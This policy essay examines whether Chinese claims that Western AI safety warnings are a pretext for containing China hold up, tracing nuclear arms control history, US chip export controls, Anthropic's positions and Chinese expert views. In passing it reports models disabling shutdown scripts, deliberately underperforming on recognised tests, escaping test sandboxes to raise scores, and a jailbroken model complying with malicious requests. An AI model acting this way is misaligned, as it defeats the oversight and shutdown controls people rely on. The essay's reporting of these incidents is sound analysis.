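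Sha says he got the decision reversed. He told his superiors that many developing countries friendly to China were sponsoring the indefinite extension, so it would be "politically wrong" to oppose them. He argued that a 25-year limit would invite other states to spend those years preparing a bomb. He also pointed out that the sponsors already made up a majority, so China would lose anyway.

Sha gave his account 21 years after the event, credits himself with the decisive role, and misdates China's accession by a year. If his account is broadly right, a negotiator with long experience of the Americans did change the outcome, but mainly by appealing to China's standing and interests. Beijing's underlying belief did not change much. In 2025, Wu was still urging Chinese strategists to stop seeing arms control as a means of restraining China. Experts therefore seem to have tipped a close decision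 without persuading the leadership that Zhou had been wrong.

By 1996 India was making China's old accusation, criticising the Western nuclear powers for pressing developing countries to sign the test ban while refusing to set a timetable for destroying their own weapons. Hinman's *Call for nuclear test ban treaty* described this as forcing the developing world to accept the nuclear monopoly. India has never signed the ban, and it tested nuclear weapons in 1998. China's foreign ministry came to call the Non-Proliferation Treaty the "cornerstone" of the non-proliferation system. Countries seem to make the charge of monopoly most easily while they are still outside the system.

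### CoCom and the climate talks

Chinese commentators have a closer precedent for export controls in CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, which Western governments set up in 1949 to keep strategic goods from communist countries. Its members, most of NATO and later Japan, had no treaty. They agreed by consensus on lists of arms, nuclear equipment and industrial goods with military uses, and each enforced the lists under its own laws. During the Korean War they imposed a stricter embargo on China than on the Soviet Union, and it remained stricter until 1957.

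In Global Times' *What is behind the rise of ‘China AI threat’ narrative* (2025), a senior editor at the People's Daily writes that CoCom was set up to keep technology from the socialist bloc and that "History is repeating itself" in AI. Global Times' *US ‘China AI threat’ narrative is a recycled tech containment strategy* (2025), published the same month, responds to Washington adding 80 companies, more than 50 of them based in China, to its export control list. Both articles discuss warnings that China will use AI for war or propaganda, not loss of control, so they show that a general suspicion of American threat claims was already in place when Amodei wrote his essay.

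CoCom is good evidence that Western governments will restrict China's access to technology for decades, but not that they hide their reasons, since they said openly that the embargo was aimed at communist military power. The Chinese case gets more support from the 1980s, when the United States valued China as a counterweight to the Soviet Union and CoCom's members relaxed the rules for China. The equipment was still just as useful to an army, so the controls depended on the West's relations with China. CoCom closed in 1994, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

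A similar argument over climate policy ended differently. Around the Copenhagen conference of 2009, Ding Zhongli, a geologist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, objected that rich countries' proposals would let their citizens keep emitting far more per person than Chinese citizens could. Gou Hongyang's book *Low-Carbon Plot* (2010) went further and presented the low-carbon agenda as a Western scheme against China. Ding's point about fairness was serious, and it was compatible with climate change being a real danger.

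China later joined the 2015 Paris Agreement, under which each country sets its own target, and in 2020 Xi Jinping promised carbon neutrality before 2060. Ding then led the Academy's work on how to reach that goal. By then China also dominated solar panel manufacturing and had a smog problem, so cutting emissions had become good for business and popular at home. That makes it hard to say how much of the change came from trust.

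### The pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The suspicion that such warnings are a pretext for containing China hardly appeared there at the time, which suggests that it is not an automatic Chinese response to them.

Zeng Yi and colleagues surveyed 566 people across China online in the days after the letter, for the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence's *Voices from China on “Pause Giant AI Experiments”* (2023). About 33 per cent supported some kind of pause, 31 per cent opposed one, and 30 per cent thought it would not work. Supporters cited loss of control and threats to human existence. Opponents said the benefits were greater, that nobody would stop, or that people were overrating the models; some called the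 letter "just a show". Zeng and his colleagues do not list containment among the reasons.

The survey does report the view that large models are dangerous "as a tool of competition between nations", but this came from supporters of a pause, and its reported share was 0.15 per cent, at most one person in a sample of 566. The respondents were not a representative sample of the country, and a summary of written answers may leave out rare ones. Even so, a widespread belief in an American plot would probably have shown up.

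Enthusiasm for a pause was lower in China than in the United States, where polls cited by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, found 51 to 61 per cent in favour. But several mainland and Hong Kong experts backed the letter (South China Morning Post, *Several Chinese AI experts back call by Musk and others*). China Daily, the state-owned newspaper that would dismiss Amodei's slowdown as a "coordinated play" in 2026, ran a column in 2023 headed *Press pause to ensure AI benefits humanity*.

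Washington's 2022 chip controls were already in force when the letter appeared, so they were not enough on their own to make Chinese readers treat a safety warning as a pretext. Unlike Amodei's essay, the letter asked for nothing against China and would have done China little harm. Chinese developers were behind GPT-4 and could have kept catching up while the Americans waited, which is why Americans such as the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt said that a pause would only benefit China. Fortune (2023) reported that Beijing was also proposing its own limits, including an official security assessment before a company could offer generative AI to the public. The letter's friendly reception is therefore weak evidence of trust, although leading Chinese technology companies said that they did not want a pause either.

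### The Global AI Governance Initiative and Bletchley Park

In October 2023, Beijing put its objection into an official document, the Global AI Governance Initiative. Xi announced it at the third Belt and Road Forum, a gathering on China's overseas infrastructure programme (Digital Watch, *China launches global AI governance initiative*). In the official English text, the government opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI" (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Global AI Governance Initiative*, 2023). It also opposes using "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" to create barriers and disrupt the global supply of AI components.

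The Initiative names no country, but a year after the chip controls, most readers would have known which one it meant. The government had also used the word "monopoly" in 1964, but its complaint has changed. Zhou objected to a treaty, while the Initiative objects to coalitions and trade barriers and asks for more international rules, under the United Nations. It says that developers should make sure AI "always remains under human control". It also demands that all countries, whatever their "social system", have equal rights to develop and use AI. Amodei's second step, an agreement among democracies, could not meet that standard, though a proposal that binds every country could.

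Two weeks later Britain held the first global AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak invited China despite objections from within his own party. Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology, attended the first day and repeated the Initiative's line about equal rights. China and the United States both signed the Bletchley Declaration. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, published by MIRI, an American institute that campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI, cites China's signature as one reason for hope.

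On the second day, a smaller group of governments and companies met without China and agreed on plans to test new models before release. Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, had said beforehand that it might not be appropriate for China to join sessions among "like-minded" countries. The British could defend this on practical grounds, since most of the companies attending were American and some of the testing concerned national security. But China had been welcome to endorse the general warning and then had no part in deciding how to respond to it. An official who had just helped write a sentence against "exclusive groups" would have seen Bletchley as one.

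### Where the nuclear comparison holds

Beijing itself now treats AI as a matter of arms control. *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), published by the State Council Information Office, covers AI and technology controls alongside outer space and cyberspace in a chapter on emerging fields.

The comparison with the 1963 test ban is strongest for an agreement that would freeze everyone at their current level. The leader would keep what it had already learned, as the Americans kept their test data, while the latecomer would lose the chance to learn it. The comparison also holds when a proposed limit is combined with a refusal to supply technology, as happened to China between 1959 and 1963 and as in Amodei's essay. It fits the pause letter badly, because a limit set at the level of the best model lets everyone with a weaker model keep improving until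 they reach it.

The comparison with the 1963 test ban does not hold for trade. The ban took nothing from China's civilian economy, which had no need for nuclear explosions. AI chips are commercial goods, and a company cut off from them may have wanted them for translation or drug research. Denying China these chips therefore does more harm than the test ban did to people with no connection to weapons, and it benefits foreign competitors. The commercial accusation against Anthropic had no real counterpart in 1963.

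Nuclear tests are also easier to detect than AI training runs. An underground explosion shakes the earth, and Johnson notes that the test ban's monitoring network picked up North Korea's tests. A training run uses a great deal of electricity, but so does a data centre answering customers' questions, and the two look much alike from outside. Zhou could cite three American explosions to the Kenyans as proof of bad faith, but a Chinese minister would have no such evidence if an American laboratory kept training during an agreed pause. An American president would find it just as hard to catch a Chinese laboratory.

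China's change of course in the 1990s also came after it had built a nuclear force it considered sufficient. If chip controls work, they keep China from reaching the equivalent point in AI, and so from coming to accept limits on AI the way it came to accept the test ban.

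## Have Western safety arguments been used to justify controls on China?

The US government began its sweeping controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022, weeks before the release of ChatGPT, and published its reasons with them. If safety warnings were a pretext for the controls, they should appear in those published reasons, in officials' speeches, or in the later rules that extended the policy.

### The rule of October 2022

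Three weeks before the rule, President Biden's national security adviser explained the thinking behind it in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2022). He said that Washington used to follow a "sliding scale" in export controls and tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors. He thought this was no longer enough for technologies on which many others depend, such as advanced logic and memory chips, where "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible". He gave economic and military reasons, saying that advances in computing bring discoveries and growth but also modernise armies. Restrictions earlier that year had led Russia to use chips from dishwashers in military equipment, and he took this as proof that export controls can wear down an adversary's forces. He did not mention AI accidents or loss of control.

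Sullivan did not say how large the lead should be, which may explain why Qian got no clear answer years later when asking people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, turned the policy into regulations. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence for sending China the most powerful computing chips, computers that contain them, and certain machines for making advanced chips. Officials would refuse most applications by default. Americans also needed a licence to help Chinese factories make advanced chips, even when they could not tell what the chips were for.

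The Bureau said China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions and logistics, improve autonomous systems for radar and jamming, and design nuclear and hypersonic weapons. It said China was also using AI surveillance tools to track its citizens "without regard for basic human rights". These are all dangers of misuse, and the Bureau did not cite loss of control as a reason.

The rule still affected many buyers outside the army. The Bureau argued that it could not reliably separate military from civilian buyers, because Beijing's policy of military-civil fusion tries to remove the barriers between civilian companies and the defence industry. A company that wanted the chips for medical research therefore faced the same presumption of refusal as a missile designer. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) describes the rules as "designed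 to impede China's AI progress". Chinese critics have good grounds to call that containment, but they would need to attack the military justification, which Washington stated openly and which did not depend on warnings about AI catastrophe.

### Loopholes and the Diffusion Rule

The 2022 limit applied to chips that had both high computing power and fast connections to other chips. Nvidia could therefore sell China the H800, a version of its leading chip with slower connections. Amodei told Schneider (2025) in *ChinaTalk* that Anthropic noticed early on that developers could train models despite the slower connections. The US government closed this loophole in October 2023. A senior official told reporters that the new rules were "really focused" on loopholes and on technical developments in semiconductors, according to Export Compliance Daily. The rules repaired the existing policy, and the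 official cited no new danger to justify them.

In January 2025, a week before Biden left office, his administration went much further with the AI Diffusion Rule. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* explains that the rule required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world. The rule also sorted countries into three tiers. According to Anthropic's *Securing America's Compute Advantage*, close allies faced few restrictions, most other countries some limits, and adversaries strict controls.

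The other new measure was a control on model weights, introduced in 2025 (Transformer mistakenly dates it to 2022). It covered only certain advanced models whose developers keep the weights private. Someone who obtains a finished model's weights can run the model without paying for the training, so chip controls alone would not keep it out of China.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* still gives a broad justification for the expanded controls, that they are necessary for national security and foreign policy. The bureau's web page about the rule, *Advanced Compute Resources*, adds that the changes would support the "responsible diffusion and use of AI". That sounds closer to the language of AI safety than anything in Sullivan's speech. But the rule was an export measure, so it restricted who abroad could get American chips and model weights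 and did not limit what American companies trained at home.

Most of the AI diffusion rule's requirements would have applied from 15 May 2025. The Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, told enforcement officials not to apply it and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The 2022 and 2023 controls on China stayed in force.

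### Chips for a fee

JD Supra reports that on 8 December 2025 Trump announced he would allow Nvidia's H200 and a comparable AMD chip to be sold to China in exchange for a 25 per cent fee to the US government. The H200 is one generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips and far better than the chips China could legally buy before.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January. Officials now judge applications for chips up to this level case by case. The exporter must certify that American customers will not wait longer for their orders, and that China will receive no more than half as many units of a product as customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must confirm the chips' performance, and the Chinese buyer must screen customers who use the chips remotely.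 Military uses remain forbidden. Applications for stronger chips still face a presumption of refusal, as do applications from Chinese-owned companies outside China. The Commerce Department has since also moved against Chinese companies that rent chips abroad.

None of the conditions the Bureau describes concerns the safety of the models a buyer will train. A Chinese laboratory can qualify for H200s without testing its systems for dangerous abilities or showing that it can shut them down. The cap of one half concerns relative strength; the Bureau says the conditions should keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States.

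Trump gave economic reasons for allowing the sales. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, he said the policy would "support American jobs, strengthen U.S. Manufacturing, and benefit American taxpayers". He did not have to explain why the risk of catastrophe had receded, because earlier officials had never based the case for the ban on that risk.

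*Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a dispute in Washington between a camp that wants to keep the best American technology at home and one that wants to export it so widely that it becomes the world's standard. The second camp argues that strict controls push other countries to develop rival products. Both camps want the United States to stay ahead, so a Chinese observer could dislike either plan for reasons unrelated to safety.

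The change of US government in January 2025 is the closest thing to a test of whether the controls depend on fears about advanced AI. Several Trump officials doubt that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most intellectual work, is close. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". The administration still kept most of the restrictions, so they can be maintained without a belief that AGI is close.

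The Trump administration dropped the Diffusion Rule and allowed sales of the H200 to China. Transformer points out that the case for cutting off China's chips is weaker if the two countries are not racing to build AGI, so belief in AGI may have supported the strictest part of the policy. But Nvidia's lobbying against the controls, or the revenue from the fee on H200 sales, could explain the loosening just as well. Doubting that AGI is near also does not mean denying every catastrophic risk.

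### The people who wrote the controls

A Chinese critic could reply that published reasons are not always the real ones, and that the people behind the rules moved in the same circles as those who warn of AI catastrophe. This is partly true. Transformer, partly relaying a WIRED investigation, traces key work on the 2022 controls to people who had overlapped at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Washington research centre, and at the White House science office. One of them, Jason Matheny, had studied existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He also worked at the National Security Commission on AI, which recommended tighter controls on chipmaking equipment in 2021.

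Another was Tarun Chhabra. A week before the October rule, he was senior director for technology and national security at the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy staff, according to the transcript of a Brookings event, *Global China* (2022). By the end of 2025 he was Anthropic's head of national security.

CSET and the RAND think tank also shared a funder, Open Philanthropy, a foundation that works on global catastrophic risks and is now called Coefficient Giving. It funded a fellowship that placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. It had given OpenAI $30 million, and its founder and former chief executive joined Anthropic in 2025. Transformer discloses that Open Philanthropy is its main funder. This makes its account more credible on this point, since it had little to gain from drawing attention to the foundation's reach.

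These connections show that people worried about AI risk had access to the people who made the rules, and that one of them, Matheny, helped make the rules himself. They do not show which argument led to the controls. Chhabra's career is weaker evidence than it looks, because he went from the government to Anthropic. His move, three years after the controls began, shows that Anthropic wanted to hire someone who had helped design them.

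According to Transformer, the Biden strategy stemmed partly from concern that the first country to build AGI would gain irreversible dominance. That concern gives officials a reason to build AGI quickly, even if they believe it will obey perfectly.

But if some of these officials privately feared losing control of AI and supported the chip rules for that reason, their public military explanation would have been a pretext, the reverse of the one Chinese commentators describe. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that in Washington one can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done. That gave officials who wanted to slow AI down good reason to talk about China, and it meant that those who wanted to contain China didn't need to talk about runaway AI.

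### Anthropic's case for a lead

The argument that chip controls make AI safer came mainly from outside the government. Anthropic has made it most fully, though the company has not always put it first. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones on some tasks at a lower cost. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei replied that this made the controls more important. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans in 2026 or 2027, and thought building it would take millions of chips. If China could get them, he wrote, the world would be "bipolar", and China might turn its industrial strength and its focus on military uses into a commanding lead. If it could not, the world would be "unipolar", at least for a time, and the United States and its allies might make their lead last by using AI to build better AI.

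In a footnote he wrote that China should still enjoy the benefits of AI in science and medicine, and that the aim was "to prevent them from gaining military dominance". The essay does not discuss loss of control. A reader in Beijing would have seen a man well known for his safety warnings making an openly geopolitical argument.

Days later, in the interview with Schneider, Amodei made the safety argument for a lead. He said that if American companies were two years ahead, they could perhaps spend six months making their systems safe and still be ahead. He said he had long thought this, but that it was "just the first time I'm talking about it". He used the argument to defend the existing chip controls and to ask for more, including a ban on the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia could still sell to China. This public argument cannot have helped introduce the original controls, which were by then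 more than two years old.

Parts of the interview suggest that Amodei's fear is sincere. He said that the existing arguments for catastrophe were nowhere near strong enough to make two rival superpowers stop, and told those who wanted a pause to find better evidence. Someone using fear as a pretext would have little reason to play down the evidence for it. He also said he would be happy for DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's safety methods. He gave up little by saying this, but someone who only wanted Chinese AI to fail would not have said it.

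In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving majority Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. It already refused customers in China, but Chinese companies had been setting up subsidiaries in other countries to get around this. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, a statement to a Senate subcommittee that December, Chhabra (2025) says Anthropic made the change because Chinese law can force companies to share data and cooperate with the army and intelligence services, and because it did not want American AI to help Chinese platforms win customers around the world.

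He says the ban puts national security ahead of short-term profit. Turning customers away does cost Anthropic money, though he doesn't say how much, and this counts against a purely commercial motive. But he also asked the government to consider restricting access to frontier models in the same way across the industry. Competitors would then lose the same customers, and the ban would no longer put Anthropic at a disadvantage.

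The testimony shows that Anthropic had largely adopted the government's earlier position. Chhabra wanted America to keep "as large of a lead as possible", the phrase Sullivan used when Chhabra worked for the National Security Council. He described China's weakness in chipmaking equipment and said the main question was "how America can keep it that way for as long as possible". He urged the administration not to allow H200-class sales, but Trump announced them six days later. His main example of the danger was also a case of misuse, a spying campaign that Anthropic attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group, in which Claude carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work against about 30 organisations.

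Safety comes up near the end, in a passage that Chinese critics could cite effectively. Chhabra proposes that America and its allies agree on voluntary standards for "trusted AI", which might begin by urging developers to test their models before release and publish the results. He complains, with some reason, that leading Chinese laboratories do not usually publish tests for misalignment. He says the standards would naturally lead to "a stronger preference for transparent American AI models" in allied markets. A Chinese laboratory could in principle meet such standards, but he also expects the framework to build agreement about the national security risks of Chinese models in particular, which makes the standards look designed to favor American ones.

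In *2028*, a policy paper published in May 2026, Anthropic argues that America and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China by closing loopholes in the chip controls and stopping unauthorised distillation. It gives three reasons for wanting this lead: authoritarian governments would use AI for repression, they would use it for war, and a close race would discourage companies and governments from taking precautions. Only the third is about the safety of AI development. Anthropic also supports talks with Chinese experts, but thinks the talks are most likely to succeed when America holds "a large capabilities advantage".

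The paper contains some of the comparative evidence missing from Amodei's September essay, in which he called Chinese laboratories less careful. Only three of thirteen leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, tested DeepSeek's R1-0528 with a common jailbreak, a trick for getting past a model's safeguards. The model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, while American reference models complied with 8 per cent on the same test. The result reflects protection against misuse in one 2025 model, and gives little evidence about whether a laboratory could keep control of a more capable system.

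Other parts of the paper go well beyond what a safety buffer requires. In Anthropic's preferred future, American AI is the backbone of the world economy, and Chinese companies compete for customers only in a small group of autocracies. An American laboratory could spend six months working carefully on a model without either condition. The paper's recommendations cover chip loopholes, distillation and the promotion of American exports, but they don't include a slowdown by American laboratories. Amodei had told Schneider how he might use the lead, but the paper covers only how to build it. Four months later, his *We Must Pace the Frontier* again linked building the lead to using it.

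### Two disputes in 2026

In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's strongest models, an order it later lifted. The order is poor evidence of a plan aimed at China, though from Beijing it looks like an extension of the chip controls to the models themselves. It also shut out the British and the Japanese, whom nobody in Washington wants to contain. Because Anthropic already refused customers in China and Chinese-owned companies elsewhere, the order changed more for its users in friendly countries. It fits the instinct, described by CSIS, to keep the best technology at home.

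American complaints about distillation are aimed at China. The dispute escalated in September, when three US security agencies issued their advisory against "malicious" extraction and China's Commerce Ministry replied that distillation was normal practice. The complaints concern how some Chinese laboratories obtain the outputs. Anthropic's paper describes thousands of fraudulent accounts set up to evade access limits and collect a model's answers in bulk. Distillation can be normal practice even if some laboratories used fraudulent accounts to do it, so the ministry and Anthropic could both be right.

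The law is less clear than either side's language implies. Anthropic calls the practice "industrial espionage", yet it also asked Congress to clarify that such attacks are illegal, which suggests it is not sure that existing law prohibits them. By May the White House science office had published a memo on the subject, and a House committee had unanimously approved a bill. Anthropic's own policy adds to the conflict because it leaves Chinese laboratories no legitimate way to buy Claude's outputs.

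Safety is a small part of the American complaint. Anthropic objects that its competitors benefit from billions of dollars of American research and use it to stay close behind. The paper also connects the dispute to chips, because distilling a model takes computing power too and tighter chip controls would make it harder. The ministry's talk of an American "monopoly" therefore has some merit as a commercial charge, but the companies made their commercial complaint openly and did not need to disguise it as a concern about AI safety.

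### What survives of the suspicion

The chip rules don't support charge (a), that the fear is feigned, because the officials who wrote them did not claim to fear losing control. Sullivan has since summed up the Biden approach on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution as "compete like hell" while keeping the competition from turning into conflict. The same administration tried to talk to Beijing about AI safety, and Amodei's understanding was that the Chinese side showed little interest. His account is second-hand, since he was not there, but it does not suggest that the administration cared about the danger only when it wanted to restrict China.

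Charge (b), that officials exploit other people's fear, has at least one good example, though it did not concern chips. Transformer reports that when Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists to call for international cooperation on AI, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard". He used the safety advocates' own term to argue against something that many of them want. Such statements make the pretext reading easy to believe, but it still fails as an account of where the controls came from, because the officials who wrote them relied on other arguments from the beginning.

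The commercial charge, (d), is still unresolved for Anthropic. Its ban on Chinese-owned customers cost it revenue, but its wider programme would remove competitors from most of the world's markets.

The record supports only charge (c), that the remedy assumes American primacy. The order of events explains why Anthropic finds this charge so hard to rebut. The US government decided in 2022 to seek the largest possible lead, for military and economic reasons. In 2025 Amodei gave a safety reason for the same lead, and his company continued to cite the military and economic ones as well. Someone who wanted the lead only for safety would want it just long enough to test and correct each new system, with a margin for error. Anthropic's 12 to 24 months could have been such a limit, but in the future the company hopes for, the lead has reached that length by 2028 and is still growing.

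## Do Chinese officials and experts think the danger is real?

Chinese suspicion that Western AI safety warnings are a pretext mostly does not come with a belief that the danger is imaginary. On 14 September 2026, while state newspapers were attacking Amodei's essay, a Chinese standards body published its own warning about AI that improves itself.

### The safety framework

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) opens with this warning. TC260 is the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards. It drafted the document under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and had published earlier versions in 2024 and 2025, according to the official notice in 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

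In the preface, the drafters write that AI has begun to accelerate itself, as models learn, optimise and recursively improve on their own. They call for vigilance about whether the technology's speed and direction will exceed what humans can foresee and control. Further on, they describe industry reports that some models altered or disabled a shutdown script to keep working after a user ordered them to stop. Others recognised a test and did worse on purpose. Some broke out of an isolated test environment into outside systems to raise their scores, which closely resembles the attack on Hugging Face. The drafters also want research into common rules for "catastrophic risks", and one of their five principles is to keep AI under human control at all times.

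Two pages after the passage on disabled shutdown scripts, the document lists export controls as another risk inherent to AI. According to the document, "individual countries" use technological monopolies and export controls to maliciously block the global supply chain, which could cut off chips, software, tools and services. A commentary in OhmyNews, a Korean news site, calls this clause the most notable in the document. It also reports that an appendix on trustworthy AI includes a right not to be forced to take sides.

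The list looks less odd in Chinese because *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so it covers both dangers. The drafters clearly resent American controls, but they also take the danger Amodei cites seriously.

The framework is non-binding guidance. In an interview carried by 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, told state television that regulators can use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies. The rules for AI agents are firmer. In May 2026 the internet regulator and two other government bodies named "operational loss of control" as a security risk, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*. Developers must improve their ability to detect, block and recover from an agent's improper behaviour. Officials have also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety.

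These concerns also predate Amodei's essay. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found growing concern about loss of control in version 2.0. On 1 September 2026, eleven days before the essay, Wang Lihong, a senior official at the internet regulator, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that escape their test environments and attack outside systems.

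### The minister of state security

Chen Yixin, who runs China's main civilian intelligence agency, published an essay in the regulator's magazine on 13 September. According to 金融界's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), he listed six risks:

1. Hostile forces can mass-produce deepfakes and political rumours that threaten China's political system and ideology.
2. AI makes cyberattacks cheaper and faster, which endangers critical infrastructure.
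3. Foreign spies can gather more secrets, and Chinese users leak data by typing it into foreign AI products.
4. "Relevant countries" use their advantage to restrict technology and monopolise industry standards.
5. Opaque algorithms and automated decisions strain social governance, and the law lags behind.
6. AI is transforming warfare, as in the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran.

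Chen's six risks do not include loss of control. An Anthropic researcher would recognise the second risk and parts of the fifth and sixth, but the first comes from the party's own priorities. Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026), a Bloomberg report, concludes that Chen sees AI mainly in terms of political control, technological sovereignty, foreign threats and strategic rivalry.

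Under his second risk, he says that two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, mark a new stage in cyberattacks. He would have little reason to cite them as a threat to China if he thought American laboratories were exaggerating their models' power to impress investors. However, he also has an incentive to stress the threat, because his ministry becomes more important as the threat grows.

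The fourth risk is the accusation against foreign powers, and here Chen does describe a pretext. He writes that these countries blacklist firms and control technology in the name of "protecting national security". So he disputes Washington's stated reason for its chip controls. He does not accuse anyone of inventing an AI catastrophe, and according to Bloomberg he did not mention the American calls for a slowdown.

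Chen's proposals include an AI safety monitoring platform, regular guidance on risks, and more research on Chinese chips and software, according to the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao. He calls AI the main battlefield of global technological competition. He sees a stronger Chinese AI industry as part of the answer to AI's dangers, much as Amodei's answer includes a larger American lead.

### A real danger, but for later?

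Many Chinese institutions accept that people could lose control of AI but do not treat it as urgent. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a safety report from a major state-affiliated think tank. The think tank's researchers acknowledged that artificial general intelligence could escape control, but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because they thought it unlikely in the near term. Institutions that hold this view may budget the same amount for the risk as they would if they dismissed it.

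Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the risks that American companies were debating, and said Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" until they could "also feel the risks". *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) quotes the remark as an example of how unhelpful the debate has become. Xu did acknowledge a need for balance. His reasoning has some logic, since Amodei himself thinks that researchers can learn little about dangerous models by studying weak ones, but it would have Chinese companies risk creating a danger in order to find out whether it exists.

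Xu's premise may also be out of date. Frontier Security, an American company, says the Chinese model Kimi K3 exploited a loophole in its isolated environment during a cybersecurity test. A recent DeepSeek paper, co-written by the company's founder Liang Wenfeng, describes agents' behaviour as potentially "untrustworthy". Thorbecke also cites Qian's argument that Chinese work on recursive self-improvement is further along than many Westerners realise, partly because Chinese researchers use different terms for it.

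### The scientists

Some Chinese scientists worried about advanced AI long before American chip controls existed. Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed laboratory, wrote in 2015 about machines that could match or surpass the human brain and improve themselves. He hoped they would be less narrow-minded than people, but admitted "whether we'll encounter angels or devils remains to be seen". In 2021 he co-wrote one of the first substantial Chinese papers on the risks of artificial general intelligence, and in 2023 he signed the letter calling for a six-month pause. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* traces his views and those of two colleagues, mostly from Chinese sources. Huang's 2015 article, like Amodei's 2016 paper, predates the rivalry over AI, which is some evidence that he was sincere.

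Huang has since moved towards a different remedy. Asked whether safety and capability conflict, he answered that one should build a stronger shield rather than blunt a spear for being too sharp. He has also called for spending as much on addressing risks as on development, though his own laboratory has not produced much safety research.

Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, comes closer to backing his statements about safety with research. He proposes that safety and capability advance at the same rate. His laboratory has produced much of China's best research on testing models for dangerous abilities. Logogram finds his plan for safe artificial general intelligence less convincing because it names research areas without explaining how they would make such a system safe.

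Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, one of the founders of AI research in China, said in 2022 that people had expected to lose control only once machines approached human intelligence. "Unexpectedly, we have already lost control", he said, while the machines were still rudimentary. He was talking about neural networks that are hard to steer and explain, and the harms he had in mind were biased algorithms and deepfakes, not human extinction. Zhang is also chief scientist at RealAI, a company that sells AI security products. Chinese critics would certainly point out a similar commercial interest if an American gave the same warning.

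At least one scientist with access to the leadership has described the danger in terms close to Amodei's. Zheng Nanning briefed the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, on AI in April 2025. At a conference in Shanghai that summer, he warned that recursive self-improvement could lead to loss of control, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. His warning in Shanghai does not show what he told the Politburo or whether its members agreed.

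Xue Lan and Yi Zeng (the Zeng Yi who surveyed Chinese opinion on the pause letter) joined Senator Bernie Sanders's panel on existential risk in April 2026. Xue had co-written the 2023 paper with Andrew Yao and others that listed human extinction as a possible outcome. That same year, Zeng signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, which put the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. Fear of AI and distrust of those who warn about it can exist in the same institution. Xue has led the Tsinghua institute where Xiao Qian, who accuses Anthropic of seeking restrictions for commercial gain, is vice dean.

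Brian Tse, who heads the research group Concordia AI, says that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but differ in how they frame and rank them. Concordia AI exists partly to build such agreement, so Tse may be inclined to see it. But Huang, Zheng, Xue and Zeng support his claim for at least part of the scientific elite.

### What Chinese readers see of Western warnings

Calvin Duff, a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, studied how mainland media cover Western writing on the subject. His article, AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026), came out in May, four months before *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He collected 61 Chinese sources that discussed four essays, each of which predicts superintelligent AI within a few years:

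| Essay | Main argument | Chinese sources |
|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness*, by Leopold Aschenbrenner | America should keep its dominance through a Manhattan Project for AI | 13 |
| *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks and two co-authors | States can deter each other from building superintelligence | 6 |
| *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues | A scenario of a US–China race to superintelligence | More than 20 |
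| *The Adolescence of Technology*, by Dario Amodei | The main dangers of powerful AI and how to defend against them | More than 20 |

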